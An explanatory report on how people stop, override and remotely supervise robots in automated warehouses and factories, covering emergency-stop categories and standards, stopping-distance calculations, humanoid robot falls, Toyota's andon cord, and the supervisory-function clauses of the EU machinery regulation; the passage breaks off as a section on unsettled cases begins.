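# Human Override and Supervisor Understanding in Automated Factories and Warehouses

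## Who and what runs an automated warehouse or factory

In an automated warehouse, machines directed by software do much of the storing, moving and sorting of goods. In an automated factory, they do much of the manufacturing. People still work in both, picking awkward items, clearing jams and repairing equipment. Some also have the authority to stop a machine, settle a case it cannot handle, or correct a decision its software has made.

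Companies and lawmakers leave these powers with people because they expect people to catch machines' mistakes. How well people do this depends on which decisions are automated, who monitors the machines, and which commands those people can give.

### One order, several layers of control

Suppose a customer orders a kettle. Some weeks earlier, staff unloaded the kettle, checked it and entered it in the warehouse management system, the software that tracks stock and orders. *New team mates in the warehouse* (2022), a study of how warehouse staff work alongside machines, divides the flow of goods into receiving and inspection, storing, order picking, packing and shipping. The customer's order starts the picking step. The warehouse management system determines that a kettle must leave storage, but it does not steer any machine.

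The fleet manager is the software that assigns tasks and routes to many mobile robots. *Human Intention Recognition for Human Aware Planning in Integrated Warehouse Systems* (Petković, Hvězda and colleagues, 2020) simulates a common layout in which the fleet manager sends a robot to the rack that holds the goods. The robot carries the whole rack to a picking station, queues there, and then takes the rack to any free storage spot. Robots without a job go to their chargers. Such fleets have 50 to 800 robots, according to the paper, so the fleet manager has to plan each route around many others.

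The German associations of carmakers (VDA) and machinery makers (VDMA) wrote a voluntary specification so that one fleet manager could direct robots from several manufacturers. The specification, VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), divides control between the fleet manager and the robots. The fleet manager assigns orders, resolves deadlocks between robots, schedules charging and communicates with doors and elevators. Each robot's own controller determines the robot's location, drives the route, carries out actions such as lifting a load, and reports its status. Some robots follow a path sent by the fleet manager, while others plan their own. In either case, the complete route map stays in the fleet manager, along with restrictions that the robot never receives, so the reason for a detour may exist only in software that a worker beside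 the robot cannot see.

Robots report problems back up through the same layers. A robot that cannot reach a point on its route must report this, make no further attempt, and wait for the fleet manager to choose what happens next. The specification sorts problems into four levels. A dirty scanner is a "warning", and the robot carries on. A low battery is "urgent", but the robot can still finish its order. If the robot tries to pick up an object that is not there, the problem is "critical". The robot stops driving and cannot complete that order, though it can accept another. A robot that has lost track of its position has a "fatal" problem, the only level that by definition requires a person. Much of what goes wrong may therefore never reach anyone's attention, largely by design.

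In this example, a fixed robot arm at the picking station takes the boxed kettle from the rack. The arm's own controller uses camera images to choose a grip, then moves the gripper. Factories have similar layers under other names: production-planning software at the top, a controller for each line below it, and a controller in each machine.

Safety functions are separate from these systems and do not depend on the kettle order. The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk that measure is meant to reduce. If the fence around the robot arm has a movable gate, for example, the regulation requires a device that gives a stop command whenever the gate is not closed and prevents the arm from starting until someone closes it. A missing or failed part must also stop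 the arm or prevent it from starting.

The separation makes sense because a worker's safety should not depend on wireless messages whose delivery is not guaranteed. Orders and immediate commands are sent on a best-effort basis, and a robot that loses its connection keeps its order and continues to the last point that the fleet manager has released. The VDA specification expressly disclaims any role as a safety standard. *What is the VDA 5050?*, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, which leads the specification's development, explains that robots must comply with local safety standards during operation.

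The two kinds of control can still help each other. Petković and colleagues assumed that every robot had a safety system that would stop it near a person, and designed a fleet manager that predicted where a straying worker was heading and moved robots out of the way. In their simulation, robots encountered people 91 percent less often than with the comparison methods. Better planning meant the safety system had to act less often, but did not replace it, and real workers are harder to predict than simulated ones.

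### The people on the floor and at a distance

Four human roles recur in accounts of these sites, though one person may fill several of them.

Floor workers pick, pack and tidy up after the machines. Some warehouses call the workers who look after robots "water spiders", according to the trade magazine DC Velocity, because they dart around the building fixing problems. They return fallen boxes to the picking zone or reset robots to their home positions. Technicians maintain and repair the machines and can change how they are set up. An on-site supervisor watches over a group of machines without operating them continuously, usually from a screen that combines reports from many robots. A remote assistant does part of this work from another building or city, responding to a robot's request for input or choosing an option for it, as the "crew chiefs" at the robotics company Plus One Robotics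 do.

The meaning of "supervisor" varies by source. DC Velocity applies the word to both water spiders and crew chiefs. *The new machinery regulation is published*, by the farm-machinery association CEMA, summarizes the role in EU law for autonomous mobile machinery as a person who receives alerts and can stop or restart the machine. Below, a supervisor is the person responsible for watching over autonomous machines without operating them continuously, wherever that person is.

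Dividing the work this way also separates knowledge of a problem from the power to fix it. A remote assistant may be able to redirect a robot with a click but has to call someone in the building to pick DVDs off the floor when a box bursts. A floor worker may see the burst box at once but be unable to give the robot any command except to stop.

Most of the executives whom DC Velocity quotes on why people remain sell systems that include human workers, but the case for keeping people does not rest on vendors alone. *New team mates in the warehouse* gives two more specific reasons. People can absorb sudden peaks in orders that exceed a machine's fixed capacity, and they can handle a wider range of sizes, weights and packaging.

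### Supervisory control

Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to define the relationship between these people and their machines. He chaired a workshop on it in 1983, and the resulting report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), explains "supervisory control" by comparing it to a manager working with office staff. The manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarize the results for the manager. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff.

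The strict definition requires the computer to "close the loop", meaning that it senses the effect of its own actions and adjusts them without waiting for the person, as a mobile robot does when it steers around a pallet. The broader definition also includes a computer that only turns commands into detailed actions, or raw data into a readable display. The two may look identical to the supervisor, who sees and acts only through the computer.

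Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps. In a warehouse it might run as follows:

1. Planning: the supervisor decides which orders the robots should handle this shift and when to shut a zone for maintenance.
2. Instructing: the supervisor enters that plan into the software.
3. Monitoring: the supervisor watches the work and makes small adjustments, such as lowering a speed limit, while automatic control continues.
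4. Intervening: the supervisor breaks into automatic control to end one task and start another, to deal with an emergency by hand, or to allow a repair.
5. Learning: the supervisor uses the experience to plan better.

The steps run at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting follow each other closely, an intervention leads back to new instructions after a longer delay, and learning changes the plan more slowly still. In a later essay, *Automation*, Sheridan added diagnosing the problem as a step between monitoring and intervening. This step matters because a person can see that something is wrong without knowing what it is.

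According to the 1984 report, a supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in a complex, partly autonomous system, and might be unable to weigh all the relevant facts even with access to them. Activity in one layer of the system tends to be hidden from the others. This is efficient while everything works, but in abnormal conditions it makes it very hard for the supervisor to tell what state the system is in. Sheridan and Hennessy therefore wanted systems that alert the supervisor to possible trouble, show only what a decision requires, and suggest courses of action or at least lay out their likely results.

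### What counts as an override

An override is a human command that replaces or cancels what an automated system is doing or has decided. The simplest example in Sheridan and Hennessy is an elevator operator who sees a passenger approaching and presses "door open" while the automatic system is closing the doors.

Industrial cases are less clear-cut, and override is easily confused with several related terms. In the earlier example of the robot arm and the kettle, the carton has torn, the arm's suction cup cannot seal against it, and two attempts to lift it have failed. The software plans a third. A supervisor who can see the kettle sliding out of the box overrides the software by canceling that attempt and sending the carton to a repacking table.

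Now suppose that the software stops after the second attempt and sends a picture to a remote assistant, who marks an undamaged patch of cardboard for the suction cup. The assistant has intervened, since an intervention is any human action on a running automated system, including help requested by the system. Sheridan's "intervening" is narrower in this respect. But the assistant has not overridden the software, because it no longer had a decision in effect for the assistant to replace.

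The torn carton is an exception in both versions, meaning a case that the machine cannot complete by its normal procedure. Software can handle an exception without involving a person. For example, it might divert any carton to a reject lane after two failed lifts. A person could then override the exception handling by calling back an undamaged carton.

Manual mode is a lasting condition, whereas an override is a single command. If a technician switches the arm to manual and moves the gripper with a hand control, the technician supplies each movement, and automatic control stays off until someone restores it. Under the VDA specification, which governs mobile robots and not fixed arms, a person can steer the robot and operate its handling devices in both "intervened" and "manual" modes. The robot keeps its order in "intervened" mode, ready to resume, but clears it on entering "manual" mode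 and so has no order to resume afterward.

A shutdown ends the machine's operation. At the end of a shift, it overrides no real decision. If the supervisor shuts down the arm to prevent the third lift, this overrides the lift but also cancels every other task the arm had waiting, and a suction cup without power may drop whatever it is holding. An emergency stop, which a person triggers to avert danger, is also an override, but it includes no instruction about what to do with the carton.

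### Five conditions for a useful override

Giving a person the power to override an automated system does not ensure that the power is useful. Bainbridge (1983) discussed how automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator rather than eliminate them, including when designers take what she called the "classic" approach of leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The argument for human override depends on five conditions, any one of which can fail while the others hold.

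1. The person notices the problem. A supervisor watching another aisle will not see the arm begin its third lift.
2. The person understands it. Someone who sees the arm hesitate might blame the camera and never look at the carton.
3. The person has a suitable command. The supervisor may know that the carton belongs on the repacking table and find that the screen offers only "retry" and "stop".
4. The person can act in time, and with a safer result. A correct command is useless once the kettle has hit the floor, and halting the arm in mid-swing could drop the kettle on somebody.
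5. The person is right often enough. A nervous supervisor who cancels every doubtful lift will save a few kettles and block many lifts that would have succeeded.

An override works only if a person notices the problem, understands it, has a command available and acts in time, so small chances of failure at each step add up. If each step succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four would succeed only about two times in three. The steps are unlikely to be independent in practice, because a person who notices late has less time to understand and act.

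Over many overrides, how often a supervisor needs to be right depends on the stakes. If a correct override saves ten minutes of cleaning and a mistaken one wastes five minutes of work, the supervisor does more good than harm by being right more than a third of the time. If a mistaken override wastes an hour, the supervisor has to be right more than six times in seven.

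## Stopping the machine

A stop command is the simplest override because the person giving it does not have to work out what the machine should do instead. There are several kinds of stop command. Some leave the motors powered, while others cut the power immediately, which can cause some machines to drop a load or topple over.

### Kinds of stop

The European Union's machinery regulation describes a normal stop, an operational stop and an emergency stop. A normal stop brings the machine safely to a complete standstill and then cuts the energy supply to its actuators, the motors and cylinders that move it. Each workstation must have a control that stops some or all of the machine, depending on the hazards there, and stop controls take priority over start controls. An operational stop leaves the energy supply on so that, for example, a robot arm waiting for a conveyor can resume quickly. Because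 a powered arm could start moving by mistake, the standstill must be monitored and maintained.

An emergency stop is a stop that a person triggers to avert present or impending danger. The current edition of the international standard, ISO 13850 (International Organization for Standardization, 2015), defines it as a function that a single human action sets off. Under the standard, the stop may also serve to prevent damage to the machine or to work in progress, so a worker who presses the button to save a pallet of glassware is using it as intended.

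A machine's own safeguards trigger a protective stop without human action. *Robot stopping functions*, a chapter of a safety manual for ABB robots, gives the example of a sensor that detects a person and sends a signal to a safety input on the robot's controller, which then stops the arm.

Engineers also classify stops by what happens to the power. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, uses three categories, and the trade magazine Control Design describes the same three as they appear in NFPA 79, an American standard:

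- Category 0: the control system cuts power to the actuators immediately, and the machine comes to rest without further control.
- Category 1: the control system uses power to brake the machine, then cuts the power once it has stopped.
- Category 2: the control system brakes the machine and leaves the power on.

An operational stop resembles category 2. According to Motor Control Warehouse, a supplier of motor controls, category 2 is not usually considered suitable for emergency stops. That leaves categories 0 and 1, and according to the ABB manual, the installer can set either one for both emergency and protective stops.

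A category 0 stop isn't always safer than a category 1 stop. *Glossaries*, an appendix to another robot manual, explains that in a category 0 stop each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop the arm stays on the path. An arm that leaves its path could hit something the programmer had routed it around. But a category 1 stop depends on the drives and their controller still working, and a fault in either may be the reason for stopping.

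### From the button to the restart

Suppose a conveyor catches a worker's sleeve and starts to pull. A colleague sees it and hits the nearest emergency stop. A timeline in the standard's first edition, ISO (1996), begins when a person becomes aware that an emergency stop is necessary. The conveyor keeps running from that moment until the colleague reaches the button.

Pressing the button opens an electrical contact that is normally closed. Motor Control Warehouse describes a trigger-like mechanism in which the contact opening and the button latching only ever happen together, however slowly someone presses. This prevents "teasing", in which a half-pressed button briefly breaks the circuit and then springs back, leaving the conveyor free to start again. ISO (2006) made mechanical latching and manual reset compulsory in the standard's second edition, and IEC (2026) issued a new edition of the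 standard for the latching devices in February 2026.

The open contact triggers the stop. In a category 1 stop, the drive brakes the belt to a standstill and the control system then cuts the power. ISO requires this to happen without further human action and without creating new hazards. The emergency stop overrides every other function in every operating mode, but it must not disable protections such as fire suppression or a device for freeing a trapped person. While the emergency stop is in effect, start commands have no effect on the stopped equipment.

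Ending the stop takes a deliberate action, usually twisting the button or pulling it out. Under the European Union regulation, releasing the button must only permit a restart, not cause one. Somebody ordinarily then has to operate a separate start control. The person who releases the button may not be able to see the whole conveyor, and the trapped worker's sleeve may still be in it. The regulation therefore requires either that the operator at the start control can make sure nobody is in the danger zone, or that the control system blocks starting while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning signal, and anyone exposed must have time to get out or prevent the start.

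As an exception, a machine in automatic mode may restart after a stoppage without human intervention if this does not create a hazardous situation. A mobile robot that halted for a pedestrian can therefore drive on once the pedestrian has gone. This is necessary in practice for a fleet of several hundred robots, because otherwise a person would have to restart a robot each time a pedestrian crossed its path. After an emergency stop, the latched button prevents automatic restart.

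ISO also notes that an emergency stop does not count as protection against unexpected start-up, so anyone reaching into the conveyor needs to isolate it from its energy sources first.

Several rules exist only to make people press the stop button sooner. The regulation requires controls that people can operate "without hesitation or loss of time", and it exempts stop controls from the rule that using one control position normally locks out the others. IDEC, which sells emergency stop switches, says that arrows showing how to release the button should not be too conspicuous, because a worker in a hurry might think they show which way to press.

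The most ambitious of these rules is in ISO's standard, which requires machines to be designed so that nobody has to consider the effects of an emergency stop before deciding to use it. For example, the designer should already have worked out whether stopping a conveyor will drop a crate somewhere else, so that the worker beside it doesn't have to.

### What a person can stop in time

The European Union regulation requires even a well-designed emergency stop to back up other safeguards, not replace them. ISO's standard has the same rule. The regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the older Machinery Directive, with no period in which manufacturers can choose between the two, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). In the United States, the workplace safety agency OSHA advises its inspectors that where the initial risk is medium or higher,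 employers should rely mainly on safe design or safeguards such as fences and sensors, rather than on complementary measures, the class to which ISO assigns the emergency stop.

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows why. A mobile robot is driving at 2 meters per second (m/s) and can brake at 1 m/s². Its stopping distance has two parts, the distance it covers before the brakes engage and the distance it covers while braking:

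stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A remote supervisor sees a person step into the robot's path. The supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to react, and the command takes another 0.3 seconds to reach the robot. In those 1.8 seconds the robot travels 3.6 meters at full speed. Braking takes another 2 meters, so the robot stops after 5.6 meters. With an onboard scanner that reacts in 0.1 seconds, the robot travels only 0.2 meters before braking and stops after 2.2 meters. A tenth of a second is realistic for a safety sensor. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, a company rulebook, appears to set about the same limit for pressure-sensitive floor mats.

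The table below gives the outcome for a person who steps out at various distances from the robot and then stands still.

| Distance to the person | Remote supervisor stops the robot | On-board scanner stops the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | Hits the person at 2.0 m/s | Hits the person at 1.5 m/s |
| 2.5 m | Hits the person at 2.0 m/s | Stops 0.3 m short |
| 4 m | Hits the person at 1.8 m/s | Stops 1.8 m short |
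| 6 m | Stops 0.4 m short | Stops 3.8 m short |

The remote supervisor makes no difference at distances up to 3.6 meters, because the robot arrives before its brakes engage. The 1.5-second figure is also optimistic, because it assumes that the supervisor is already looking at the right robot. A supervisor who first spends ten seconds on another screen adds 20 meters to the stopping distance.

Lowering the robot's speed shortens the stopping distance far more than reacting faster does. If the supervisor reacts half a second faster, the robot stops one meter sooner. If the robot drives at 1 m/s instead of 2 m/s, it stops in 2.3 meters with the original reaction time, nearly as short a distance as the scanner achieves at full speed. This is one reason to limit speed wherever people walk, whatever other safeguards are in place.

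A human stop is therefore useful mainly against dangers that build up over many seconds and those that no sensor on the machine can detect. A worker may smell smoke, or see a stack of boxes lean a little further at every turn. A worker may also notice a plank sticking out of the load at head height, which a scanner that sweeps a flat plane near the floor will miss. A human stop can also limit an injury that has already begun, as with the sleeve in the conveyor. It cannot protect someone who steps out right in front of a moving robot. In the first row of the table, the scanner fails too, and only a barrier or a lower speed would have prevented the collision.

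### Balancing robots

Even a timely stop can hurt someone, and humanoid robots are the clearest example. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so it falls when the power goes off. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, written from a safety supplier's point of view, argues that the fall could be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. Some models now weigh nearly 200 pounds, according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, a Wall Street Journal report. Manufacturers told the reporter they knew of no one killed or seriously hurt by a humanoid, though few of these robots have worked close to people yet.

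Agility Robotics, an American manufacturer, says it ran into the problem with its robot Digit. Its *Built for the Real World* recounts that early versions had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new risk, because Digit fell over when communication with the controller failed. The company later put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, this stop keeps the power on until the robot can stop gently. Although this is a manufacturer's account of its own product, the admission about the falls is fairly believable because it goes against the company's interest. The company also concedes that these changes did not make Digit safe to stand next to, and the robots it has deployed still work behind barriers.

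A category 1 stop works for a humanoid only if its balance control keeps working until the robot reaches a posture it can hold without power. If a knee motor has failed, the robot may be unable to reach one. The German company Neura Robotics told the Wall Street Journal that its 176-pound humanoid first tries to recover its balance and, if it cannot, collapses in on itself instead of toppling outward. On Rainbow Robotics' legged robot RBQ, the emergency stop button puts every joint into "high damping", where it resists outside forces but accepts no commands, so the robot should sink rather than drop. The manual still advises users to allow up to about a meter for safety-related stops on flat ground, and more on slopes. Dexmate avoids the problem by putting its robots on heavy wheeled bases.

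Existing standards do not fully cover these machines. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, has a 2025 edition. Its second part incorporates an earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people, including limits on contact force and pressure, according to Humanoid Liability, an unsigned website and not a strong source. Those limits apply to contact with a robot, not to a robot falling on somebody. BSI, the British standards body, argued for a separate standard because ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots.

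That separate standard is ISO 25785-1. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, so experts were still commenting on the text. It covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or balance on wheels, in workplaces closed to the general public. A planned second part covers integrating these robots into a workplace. ISO is also drafting a standard for ordinary industrial mobile robots, which excludes robots that balance this way.

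In ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, said that work on an ISO safety standard for humanoid robots received formal approval in May 2025. Publication is planned for around May 2028. Until then, manufacturers have general principles but no agreed test of whether a humanoid's emergency stop is good enough.

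### Loads, grippers and fleets

The same difficulty arises with much older machines. A hoist that loses power with a crate in the air must not drop it. The European Union regulation requires that no moving part of a machine, and no piece it is holding, fall or fly out, including when the power fails. A hoist can meet this requirement with a brake that springs hold shut and only electric power can open. OSHA warns that a burst hydraulic line can let an arm drop on a worker. Pressing stop does not help much then, because the pressure is already gone. Even a locked hoist can leave a crate hanging over someone, so stopping it only gives people time to clear the area below.

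A safe stop often halts the arm but keeps the gripper on, because a suction cup or an electromagnet holds an object only while it has power. ISO notes that magnetic clamps and brakes may have to keep running during an emergency stop. The European regulation also allows certain circuits to stay live to hold parts while technicians isolate the machine for maintenance, if the manufacturer takes special steps to protect the technicians.

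But if the gripper has closed on a worker's hand, a stop that maintains the grip keeps the worker trapped. This is why ISO forbids an emergency stop from interfering with the release of trapped people, and why the regulation allows the stop to trigger "safeguard movements" where necessary, such as opening a clamp or backing a roller away. No single rule about power covers both cases, so the designer has to know what the gripper might be holding.

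Stopping one robot in a dense fleet is usually safe for the people nearby, at least at first. A halted robot with a stable load is little more than an obstacle, and its neighbors should detect it and stop or go around. But it may block an escape route or a fire door, and other robots may queue behind it until the fleet manager finds new routes. If it cannot be restarted remotely, someone has to walk in among moving machines to fetch it. Where machines work as a unit, as when a robot feeds a press, the European Union regulation requires that a stop also be able to halt related equipment whose continued operation could be dangerous.

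The regulation lets a manufacturer leave out the emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures that the danger calls for. A heavy grinding wheel that takes two minutes to coast to a stop, whichever button someone presses, might qualify. Hand-held machines are also exempt. A humanoid robot probably isn't exempt, because a controlled stop would reduce the risk even if cutting the power would increase it. The regulation would then require its emergency stop to halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks".

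### How much one button should stop

On a large site, somebody has to decide which machinery each emergency stop button will stop. ISO calls this predetermined section of machinery the button's "span of control". It might be a single robot, an aisle or the whole building.

Wide zones are safer in one respect, because the person who presses the button does not need to know exactly which machine is causing the danger. But they also interrupt more work. Suppose a warehouse has 100 robots that each make 20 deliveries an hour. Stopping all of them for ten minutes loses about 333 deliveries. Stopping only a zone of ten robots loses about 33, and perhaps some more from traffic backing up at the edge of the zone. Apart from that traffic, the ratio between the two losses depends only on the share of the fleet that stops.

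A stop button that covers only a narrow zone interrupts less production but may leave the dangerous machine running. A worker could press the nearest button while the robot about to hit a colleague belongs to the next aisle's zone. ISO's rule that workers should not have to weigh the effects of a stop before pressing the button implies that each button should cover every machine that could hurt someone in view of it, even if zones then overlap. Microsoft requires a stop to cover hazards inside a robot cell and at its interface with neighboring areas, where a zone that is too narrow would be most likely to fail.

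A zone-wide emergency stop for mobile robots needs its own safety-rated link, and each robot needs to stop by itself if that link fails. The fleet manager's wireless commands may not arrive, so a stop that relied on them alone could miss a robot that was out of contact.

### Toyota's cord, and whether people hesitate

No technical standard can remove the worker's own reasons for hesitating to press the button. If pressing it means 333 fewer deliveries, the worker may reasonably wonder what the shift manager will say. Under ISO's rule, the worker doesn't have to worry about how the machine will respond, but the rule doesn't cover the manager's reaction.

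Toyota has dealt with a version of this problem on its assembly lines for decades. A worker who notices something wrong pulls an overhead rope or, in some plants, presses a button. According to a 1992 company booklet quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), a numbered lamp then lights up on a large signboard, the "andon", to call the supervisor. The line keeps moving until it reaches the next "fixed position", the point at which everyone on that stretch has completed one work cycle, and stops there.

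The interval gives the team leader perhaps 5 to 30 seconds to solve the problem, according to Lean Blog (2026), a site about Toyota-style manufacturing. If the leader succeeds, the line never stops. A passage from Toyota's Kentucky plant, reproduced by Gemba Academy, describes the cord as "more of an alert system" than a line stop. Workers there also pull it when they cannot keep up or when a part is faulty. An actual stop affects only one segment of the line, because buffers of unfinished cars between segments keep the others running, according to Lean Blog (2024).

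This means that a worker only has to believe something is wrong to pull the cord. The team leader, who arrives within seconds according to Lean Blog's *Toyota Andon Cords and Buttons* (2014), takes responsibility for whether the line stops. Because the line stops at a fixed position, nobody has to abandon a half-tightened bolt. In terms of the five conditions, a factory can tolerate a worker being wrong much more often when a mistaken pull takes a few seconds of a team leader's time than when it stops production for ten minutes.

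Evidence that cost or blame deters people is harder to find. Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007) contrasts about 2,000 cord pulls at Toyota with 2 at Ford and attributes the gap to a difference in culture and management, though it adds that pulling the cord "doesn't come naturally" even at Toyota. The gap is so large that some reluctance at Ford seems likely, but this is a blog's comparison of two companies, and a plant's number of pulls also depends on its size, how many defects it has, and whether workers can report them another way. The cord is mainly for production and quality problems, and someone who will not stop a line over a loose trim panel may well stop it for a trapped hand.

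The cord is also unsuitable as a model for an emergency stop, because the robot in the earlier calculation would travel 10 to 60 meters in 5 to 30 seconds. An automated warehouse could still borrow the idea by giving workers a second command next to the emergency stop. This command would call a supervisor and let the robot finish its current move before holding. Workers could then act on a doubt with little disruption and keep the red button for danger. They would need to be able to tell the two apart without thinking, because using the slower command in an emergency would delay the stop.

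## What a remote supervisor may order a machine to do

After a machine stops, someone has to get it moving again or out of the way. A person beside it can look underneath first, but a remote supervisor has only the information sent by the machine and its cameras. The safety of a remote order therefore depends on what the machine still decides for itself and on whether its safety functions can block the order. From January 2027, European Union law will also restrict the orders that some remote supervisors can give.

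### From restarting to driving

The table ranks five orders by how much of the machine's own decision-making each one replaces. The ranking applies to a mobile robot whose safety functions work independently of the remote link.

| Order | What the person decides | What the machine still decides | Safety functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | That work can continue | Task, route, speed and every movement | All active; a scanner that detects someone keeps the robot still |
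| Move to a safe position | That the robot should leave | The path, and often the parking place | All active |
| Choose among options | One answer, such as where to grip a box | Which options to offer, and how to carry out the chosen one | All active |
| Change a task or route | A new goal or path | Steering, speed and how to avoid obstacles | All active, though the new route may call for a lower speed limit |
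| Drive directly | Direction and speed at each moment | Little beyond balance and its own speed limit | Ideally all active, but they may block the movement the person wants |

The order of the rows is a poor guide to danger. A restart replaces almost none of the machine's decisions, but it sets the machine moving when somebody may be relying on it to stay still, such as a worker reaching under the robot for a dropped parcel. Marking the wrong patch of cardboard for a suction cup usually causes only one failed lift.

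A remote assistant who chooses among options is limited to what the machine suggests. If the software offers three grips, all on the torn side of the carton, the assistant needs a fourth option, "none of these". Without it, the assistant will probably pick the least bad grip. Changing one robot's route can also affect robots the assistant was not looking at, because the fleet manager planned their routes around the original one.

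Direct driving is the order most likely to conflict with the safety functions. If a robot is wedged against a rack, its scanner detects the rack a few centimeters away and blocks all movement, including the movement that would free the robot. A designer could let the remote driver mute the scanner and drive out at low speed, but the driver would then be the only protection for anyone standing beside the robot, and would be relying on a camera to see them.

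### When orders conflict

A technician switches a robot to manual mode to pull a strap out of its wheel. A remote supervisor, who sees only that the robot has not moved for ten minutes, orders a restart. Under the European Union's machinery regulation, the selected mode overrides everything except the emergency stop, so the restart order should have no effect. The mode selector must lock in each position, or the manufacturer can replace it with another method, such as a login, that restricts certain functions to certain operators.

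This protects the technician only if the technician selected manual mode. Someone who kneels beside a robot that is waiting in automatic mode has not taken control of it. The regulation also does not give the person beside the machine priority over the person at a distance. Using one control position normally locks out the others, so if a supervisor takes control first, the technician has only the stop controls. Designers should normally give priority to the person beside the machine, who can see more and is in more danger. ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, does this for robots under local control by prohibiting any other source from starting the robot while someone beside it is using a hand-held control.

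Orders can also conflict with the machine's own safeguards. For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation requires the control system to perform the safety functions by itself even when a remote supervisor has given an order. As a result, the supervisor can overrule the robot to stop it but not to make it drive on. A supervisor who sees a person in the aisle can stop the robot even if its software finds the aisle clear. But if the scanner detects a person where the supervisor sees only a hanging plastic sheet, the robot stays put until somebody walks over and moves the sheet. This restriction is reasonable because a mistaken stop wastes a few minutes, while a mistaken order to drive on could kill someone.

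In a fleet of 200 identical robots, a supervisor can send a correct order to the wrong one. The regulation requires each remote control unit to clearly identify the machine it controls, and each remote-controlled machine to respond only to the units intended for it.

### Slow and lost connections

A delay in the connection hardly affects a restart or a choice of grip, because the arm waits for the remote assistant's answer. A two-second delay makes it wait two seconds longer.

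Direct driving is different, because the person has to see the result of each movement before making the next. William Ferrell, an engineer working at MIT in the 1960s, studied people who handled objects with a remote manipulator through an artificial delay. They learned to make a small movement, wait to see what it did, and then make another. The time they lost can be estimated simply:

time lost = number of movements × round-trip delay

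If aligning a gripper takes eight small movements and the operator waits out the delay after each one, a delay of 0.3 seconds adds 2.4 seconds to the job and a delay of 2 seconds adds 16. A driver can't wait like this while a robot is moving. If the picture is 0.2 seconds old and the command takes another 0.2 seconds to arrive, a robot traveling at 1.5 m/s covers 0.6 meters before the command can affect it, even if the driver reacts instantly.

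The European Union requires a remote-controlled mobile machine to stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, the machine receives a stop signal, the machine detects a fault in a safety-related part, or no "validation signal" arrives within a specified time. The validation signal is a regular message confirming that the link still works. The manufacturer chooses the time limit. A robot moving at 1 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s² travels 1 meter after its last validation signal if the limit is half a second, and 3.5 meters if the limit is three seconds. But if the signal drops for a second whenever the robot passes behind a steel rack, the half-second limit will stop it at every rack.

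Autonomous robots don't need a person's signal to steer, so a designer can let them finish a movement after losing the connection. Under the VDA specification, a disconnected robot continues to the last point the fleet manager released, which keeps it from stopping in a doorway. It is less certain whether this behavior will satisfy the new European law.

### The supervisory function, clause by clause

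The older Machinery Directive assumed that a moving machine had a driver. The new regulation adds rules for a person who does not drive, in Annex III, which sets out safety requirements for design and construction.

Section 3.1.1 defines "autonomous mobile machinery" as having a mode in which it ensures all its essential safety functions "without permanent interaction of an operator". It defines a "supervisor" as a person responsible for supervising such machinery, without setting qualifications or limiting the number of machines. The "supervisory function" is remote, "non permanent" surveillance through a device that receives information or alerts and can give "limited orders". The supervisor may therefore stop watching at times, and the machine has to remain safe during those periods.

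Section 3.2.4 begins with "where relevant", so some autonomous machines need no supervisory function, but the section gives no criteria for deciding which ones. A fleet working in a sealed zone that nobody enters might be an example, since another section allows a protected enclosure instead of detecting people.

The function may "only" allow the supervisor to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. This permits the orders in the first two rows of the table above, but not choosing an option, changing a task or driving.

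The function must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. "Indirectly" presumably covers cameras. The condition makes sense for a restart, but applying it literally to a stop would be bad design, because a supervisor whose camera had just failed could no longer stop the robot. Another part of the annex requires that nothing impede the automatic or manual stopping of moving parts. Manufacturers would do better to follow that requirement and keep the remote stop available at all times.

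While the function is active, the machine must give the supervisor "a complete and accurate view" of its operation, movement and safe positioning. It must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention. This second requirement is the most ambitious in the section. A robot can report a low battery or a blocked path, but it has no obvious way to report something its designers never equipped it to detect.

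Finally, the machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is inactive. The regulation doesn't define "inactive". It could mean that nobody has switched the function on, that nobody is at the desk, or that the wireless link has dropped for two seconds. If the link drops and a robot carries on to its last released point, it breaks the rule under the third meaning but complies under the first, even if the supervisor has also left the desk. A sensible rule would probably allow short interruptions and require the robot to park itself after longer ones, but the regulation has no such provision.

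### Three cases the text does not settle

In the first case, a remote assistant marks a patch of cardboard for a fixed robot arm. An arm bolted to the floor is not mobile machinery, so the supervisory function and its short list do not apply. The general rules still apply, including those described earlier on starting a machine when someone may be in the danger zone.

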